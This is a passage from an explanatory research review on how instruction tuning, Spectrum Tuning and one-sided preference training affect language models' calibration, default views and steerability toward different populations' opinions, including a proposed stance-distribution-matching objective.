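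*Calibration error* measures this overconfidence by grouping predictions of similar probability and comparing that probability with how often they come true. The average gap was 1.5 points for the pretrained Gemma, 22.3 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.6 after Spectrum Tuning. Instruction tuning harmed Llama's calibration much less, so the effect evidently depends on how a developer trains the assistant.

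The instruction-tuned Gemma loses little accuracy when the goal is only to predict a person's most likely answer, but simulating a population by drawing answers from its probabilities would produce far too little disagreement. Temperature scaling might correct part of this problem without any training, as it did for GPT-4 in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows the models' unscaled probabilities, so it may overstate how much useful information instruction tuning removed.

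After the main experiments, Sorensen and colleagues suspected that they had trained the models too little. They reduced the number of sequences used for each weight update from 2,048 to 512, so that the same data produced more updates. Gemma's accuracy on the survey rose to 44.7% while its loss stayed at 1.36, and the other two models reached about 45% accuracy. These results may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers chose this setting after seeing the test scores.

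Across all the multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, stayed about the same in ten and fell in two. One of the two falls was Llama's, from 42.0% to 33.4% on predicting which flights someone prefers.

On free text, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained model. In one test, models predicted opinions of two or three sentences by British residents, given one or two earlier opinions by the same person as examples. Gemma's loss was 164 both before and after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 203 for the instruction-tuned version. Gemma was therefore as good at predicting how a person would word an opinion before Spectrum Tuning as after it. The loss measures how probable the real text was, but not whether a reply written by the model would take the same side as the person.

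### Does the model learn to use the examples?

A lower loss could mean that the model makes better use of examples, or that it starts from better guesses before it has seen any. Sorensen and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows averages over the three models. The loss and accuracy are for multiple-choice tasks with examples, and are given relative to the full method. The last column shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from real distributions when the prompt contains a description but no examples. Lower loss and divergence are better.

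| Training | Loss | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |
| Penalty on the first output only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.067 |
| Penalty on the last output only | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.103 |
| 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.086 |
| 3,900 sequences from ordinary benchmarks | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.111 |
| Full method, starting from the instruction-tuned model | 1.08 | 1.02 | 0.069 |
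| None (pretrained) | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.083 |
| None (instruction-tuned) | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.228 |

A model trained only on the first output in each list is not trained to use examples, yet its loss was 3% higher than the full method's and its accuracy was the same. Training on a small set of ordinary benchmark questions in the same format gave about the same loss and accuracy. Most of the improvement over the pretrained model on multiple-choice tasks therefore seems to come from learning the format and the range of plausible answers, rather than from learning to make better use of a person's earlier answers.

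Training with examples did help models generate varied text. When the prompts contained three examples and no description, the fully trained models produced 42 different valid outputs in 100 attempts, compared with 33 for models trained only on first outputs.

The content of the data mattered most for matching populations. Training on benchmark questions, which have one right answer, left the models further from real distributions than pretraining alone (0.111 compared with 0.083). Training on the same amount of data from Spectrum Suite roughly preserved the pretrained model's score, and training on the full set improved it. On GlobalOpinionQA, with only the country named, Gemma's divergence was 0.094 before further training, 0.270 after instruction tuning and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

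The harm from instruction tuning also appears largely reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models, the relative loss fell from 2.62 to 1.08, and the divergence was as low as when they started from pretrained models. A developer could recover most of the lost steerability without the pretrained weights.

### Larger models, chat and safety

The Spectrum Tuning experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues expect the results to hold for larger models but have not tested this. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that companies do not release the pretrained versions of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the results hold for those. The experiments did not compare Spectrum Tuning with GPO or with SFT on the target group's own answers, so they don't show which method makes the best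 use of a given set of survey results.

A model trained this way is a poor assistant. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Gemma scored 0.41 after Spectrum Tuning, close to the pretrained version's 0.44 but far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.81. Sorensen and colleagues think it may be possible to combine the two kinds of training, but they also think the goals may conflict so much that users will need separate models for chat and for simulating people.

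Safety is another open problem. Like pretrained models, models trained with Spectrum Tuning try to follow any description and examples they are given. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training the model to refuse to produce outputs that violate a policy, but have not done so. Zhao and colleagues warn that GPO can align a model with a group's harmful preferences as readily as with its other views, and they did not measure how it affects harmlessness or helpfulness.

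## Does training a model towards one view make it harder to steer?

Training a model on only one side of a disagreement makes it worse at taking the other side, even when prompted to. A further round of training can restore most of the lost ability, so the model seems to retain the opposing view but lose access to it. The main experiments used explicit instructions, though, so applying their results to few-shot conditioning is an inference.

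Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often follow examples less well than their pretrained versions, but could not tell which part of the training was responsible. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause by training models towards a single view and testing them as training progressed.

### Two separate effects

*Default collapse* means that a model almost always expresses the same view when the prompt doesn't specify one. *Steerability loss* means that instructions to take another view become less effective. A model can show default collapse without steerability loss. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch to vegan ones as soon as a user mentions being vegan.

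Dierking and colleagues took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural dimension. One dimension is attitudes to authority. For example, someone who disagrees with a team leader can defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. The other five contrast individualism with collectivism, flexibility with predictability, competition with care, long-term with short-term thinking, and indulgence with restraint.

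The researchers trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each side of each dimension. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. On Llama 3.1 they also used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the older preference-based method with a separate reward model. They excluded all questions about work and family from the training data, and a third of the remaining questions.

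They tested each copy with three kinds of prompt. A neutral prompt measured its default choice. In a steering prompt, they stated a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instructions for both sides, so a model that always picked its trained side would score zero. In a recognition prompt, they gave the same principle but asked only which of the two actions fitted it, regardless of the model's own preference. The model again had to be right for both sides.

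### How far the models moved

The table shows the results for SFT on Llama 3.1 and for a smaller experiment on political questions from Pew surveys. The two sides in that experiment were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The defaults start at 50% because the researchers trained equal numbers of copies towards each side. The last column shows the effect of a repair they tried afterwards.

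| Share of held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values: trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Cultural values: follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Cultural values: recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Political questions: trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Political questions: follows both instructions | 46% | 31% | 66% |
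| Political questions: recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |

On cultural values, Llama lost most of its steerability early in training. After 48 training steps, each on a single question, it followed both instructions on only 27% of questions. The effects carried over almost completely to work and family, two topics absent from the training data. The other two models showed the same general pattern. On the five dimensions where the untrained Llama had a clear leaning, it lost steerability faster when trained against that leaning.

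The models trained only on multiple-choice questions, but their written answers changed too. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side being rated. Llama's default score for the trained side rose from 4.0 to 6.1. When told to argue for the opposite side, it scored 6.3 for that side before training, 5.9 after 48 steps and 5.1 at the end. Steerability therefore declined later and less in written answers than in multiple choice. At one late checkpoint, the models picked the trained answer to almost every multiple-choice question whatever the instruction, but their written answers still leaned slightly towards the side they were told to take.

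The DPO results show that a model's default can narrow without a large loss of steerability. With β set to 2, which ties the model closely to its starting point, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely, but the model still followed both instructions on more than 80% of questions. With β = 0.05, it did so on fewer than 25%. A β of 2 is much more cautious than the usual values of 0.1 or less.

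With RLHF, defaults shifted further as the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The trained side's share was 52% under the strongest penalty and 92% under the weakest. Disagreement in the preference data did little to prevent this. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the reward models still learned to favour the majority side on nearly every question, and the share under the weakest penalty was 93%. When they reversed 45%, the reward models barely distinguished between the two sides, and the share fell to 70%. The reward models' tendency to favour the majority adds to the pull towards it that DPO's loss function already creates.

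The RLHF evidence on steerability is weaker. In multiple choice, steerability fell faster under weaker penalties, but in free text the models with the weakest penalty ended up among the most steerable. Many of the RLHF models also put most of their probability on something other than the answer letters A and B, so their multiple-choice scores compare two small probabilities. A few SFT copies had the same problem, but the main result doesn't depend on them, because steerability was never above 0.9% in the six SFT copies that still put at least 80% of their probability on the two letters. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

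### Cannot or will not?

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer that fits the requested view, or it may identify that answer and still give its usual one. The recognition test is meant to separate these cases. On cultural values, recognition fell at much the same rate as steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where the model failed to recognise the two sides. In a smaller number of cases, the model recognised both sides but did not follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues conclude that most of the failures occur because the model cannot identify the requested answer, and that only a few occur when it can.

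To test this link, they trained the final Llama copies only on recognition questions covering both sides (the repair in the table). Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% after a few updates, while most copies kept their trained default. The exceptions were the copy trained towards short-term thinking, which afterwards gave the trained answer on only 35% of questions, and the copy trained towards competition, which gave it on 74%. Free-text steering also recovered, to slightly above its original level, but about 13% of the written answers were unusable.

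The models probably still knew what the opposing view involved. Otherwise, they could hardly have written answers that leaned towards it, and a short round of training on other questions would not have restored the knowledge so quickly. The recognition test also asks the model to choose between the same two kinds of answer as the training did, so a strong habit of choosing one kind would lower the score even if the knowledge were intact. As Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related task, since the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording.

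The political questions, which are the material closest to political opinion surveys, fit the explanation less well. Before training, the model followed both instructions on 46% of them but recognised both sides on only 13%. During one-sided training, its steerability fell to 31% while its recognition rose to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the loss of steerability here. Practice in recognising views still helps with steering, since recognition training raised both scores well above their original levels.

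Evidence from a model's activations also suggests that training can suppress political views without erasing them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences. The pretrained version completed "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, while the instruction-tuned version described the proposal neutrally. Earlier work had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the instruction-tuned version's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Instruction tuning reduced the spread of the 84 sentences along this direction by more than two thirds, but the direction remained, and amplifying it could still produce partisan text. The comparison is imperfect because the direction comes from the instruction-tuned version, and positions along it may not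 have the same political meaning in the pretrained version.

### What this implies for examples

Dierking and colleagues steered by stating a principle and forcefully ordering the model to obey it. They did not put example opinions in the prompt, and examples could work better or worse. An example directly shows the kind of answer the target gives, so the model has less need to work out what an abstract principle requires. But a few examples may be weaker than an order that overrides "every other consideration".

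On the Bayesian account of few-shot conditioning, one-sided training could make examples less effective in two ways. It could lower the prior odds of a speaker who holds the opposing view, or it could reduce the evidence that each example provides. Suppose training lowers the odds from even to 1 in 1,000. If each example still doubles the odds, ten examples bring them back to about even, but if each one now multiplies the odds by only 1.1, it takes 73 examples.

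Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five hidden sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. A little supervised fine-tuning mainly lowered the starting probability of the other four, meaning their probability before the model saw any examples. More fine-tuning also made the models worse at predicting text from those four sources. Direct preference optimisation disrupted the models' predictions for all five sources, including the favoured one. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, several discouraged personality traits had a lower starting probability than in the pretrained version, but the model still showed them when given enough examples. Ordinary assistant training may therefore mostly raise the number of examples needed to steer a model. Heavier one-sided training could do more lasting damage, but the evidence for that comes from the small models trained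 on artificial text.

### Reward models and named groups

If a reward model prefers the same answer whichever group the prompt names, RLHF rewards the language model for ignoring the group.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, converting their scores for each question's possible answers into an opinion distribution. Elle then tried to steer the models toward demographic groups with a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the demographic trait followed by its answer. The prompts barely changed how well the reward models matched the groups, with effect sizes of 0.064 to 0.148, and the match was usually better without any steering. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Elle did not use them to train a language model, so the effect on steerability after RLHF is again an inference.

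Reward models respond more to a full description of a person. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges could pick which of two replies a simulated user would prefer. With no information about the user, the best model was right 42% of the time. With about 200 statements of the user's values and four style preferences, its accuracy rose to about 75%. Accuracy was over 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant preferences, partly because the researchers had kept only items that a strong model got right under those conditions. The models had difficulty finding the relevant statements among the rest. When a user's values favoured one reply and their style preferences favoured the other, all six models tended to choose the reply that matched the style preferences.

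However, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a user's past questions and accounts of their situation made standard reward models less accurate, because the models hadn't been trained on such information. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that language models usually predicted a group's most common answers to OpinionQA survey questions better when given a profile of the group's values than when given its name.

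### Rewarding quality while protecting a mix of views

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective to prevent default collapse. A developer chooses a target mix of views, such as half for each side, and training maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − κ KL(p‖q)

Here r is the reward, p is the mix of views in the model's replies, and q is the target mix. The symbols π, π_ref and β mean the same as in the DPO loss. The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, and κ sets how strongly the third term keeps p close to q.

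If p_R is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, the best possible mix for a given prompt is proportional to

p_R^(1−α) × q^α, with α = κ / (κ + β)

Suppose two views start out equally likely, and replies that take the first earn 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.05, ordinary RLHF ends up favouring the first view by about 22,000 to 1. Adding the extra term, with a half-and-half target and κ = 1, reduces the first view's share to about 62%. Lowering β further hardly changes this figure, so the second view remains common even when training optimises harder for reward. Dierking and colleagues prove that the extra term changes how often each view appears, but leaves the relative proportions of replies within each view the same as under ordinary RLHF.

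Their practical version, *stance-distribution matching*, estimates the mix during training. One language model picks out the prompts relevant to the chosen dimension, and another rates each sampled reply on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Unlike GDPO, the method needs no belief labels in the training data. But it pools the ratings across all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target by taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. That may be acceptable in an assistant, but it would not reproduce a population's split on any single survey question.

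The researchers have tried the method in only two runs, both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each, they rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix for a different dimension. In the first run, the rewarded side's share rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side's share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. With the weights they used, α would be 0.99, so the ideal solution would almost exactly match the target. Training fell well short of that, especially in the second run, where many questions involved both dimensions and the two goals partly conflicted. The runs also don't show whether the models remained steerable. The method addresses default collapse, and a model with a balanced default could still be poor at following instructions to take a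 side.

### When a narrow default is useful

Most prompts don't say whose view the user wants, so a model needs a default. A consistent default makes the model more predictable, and developers use preference training to make unwanted replies rare. A default can also be narrow without being partisan. For example, Tam's instruction-tuned Llama almost always responded to political prompts in the same balanced way. Many users of a general assistant may prefer that to a view drawn at random from public opinion.

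Steerability matters when the user or the context has made clear which view is wanted. A model that can express only its default view serves people who share that view, but is of little use for simulating anyone else. Even a model that gives just one view needs to understand the others to summarise a debate fairly or answer an objection. Dierking and colleagues regard steerability as necessary but not sufficient for alignment with people who disagree, because a model must also work out which principle applies when nobody states it.

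Ghate and colleagues warn that better steering methods could also help someone push users towards an ideology, so a developer may want a model to decline some requests to take a side. One-sided training is a crude way to do this because it weakens the model's response to every request for the opposing view, including those from a survey researcher or a student preparing for a debate. Recognition training and DPO with a large β both left models with a strong default that instructions could still override. A developer could add refusals for particular uses to such a model without making it worse at identifying the views involved.
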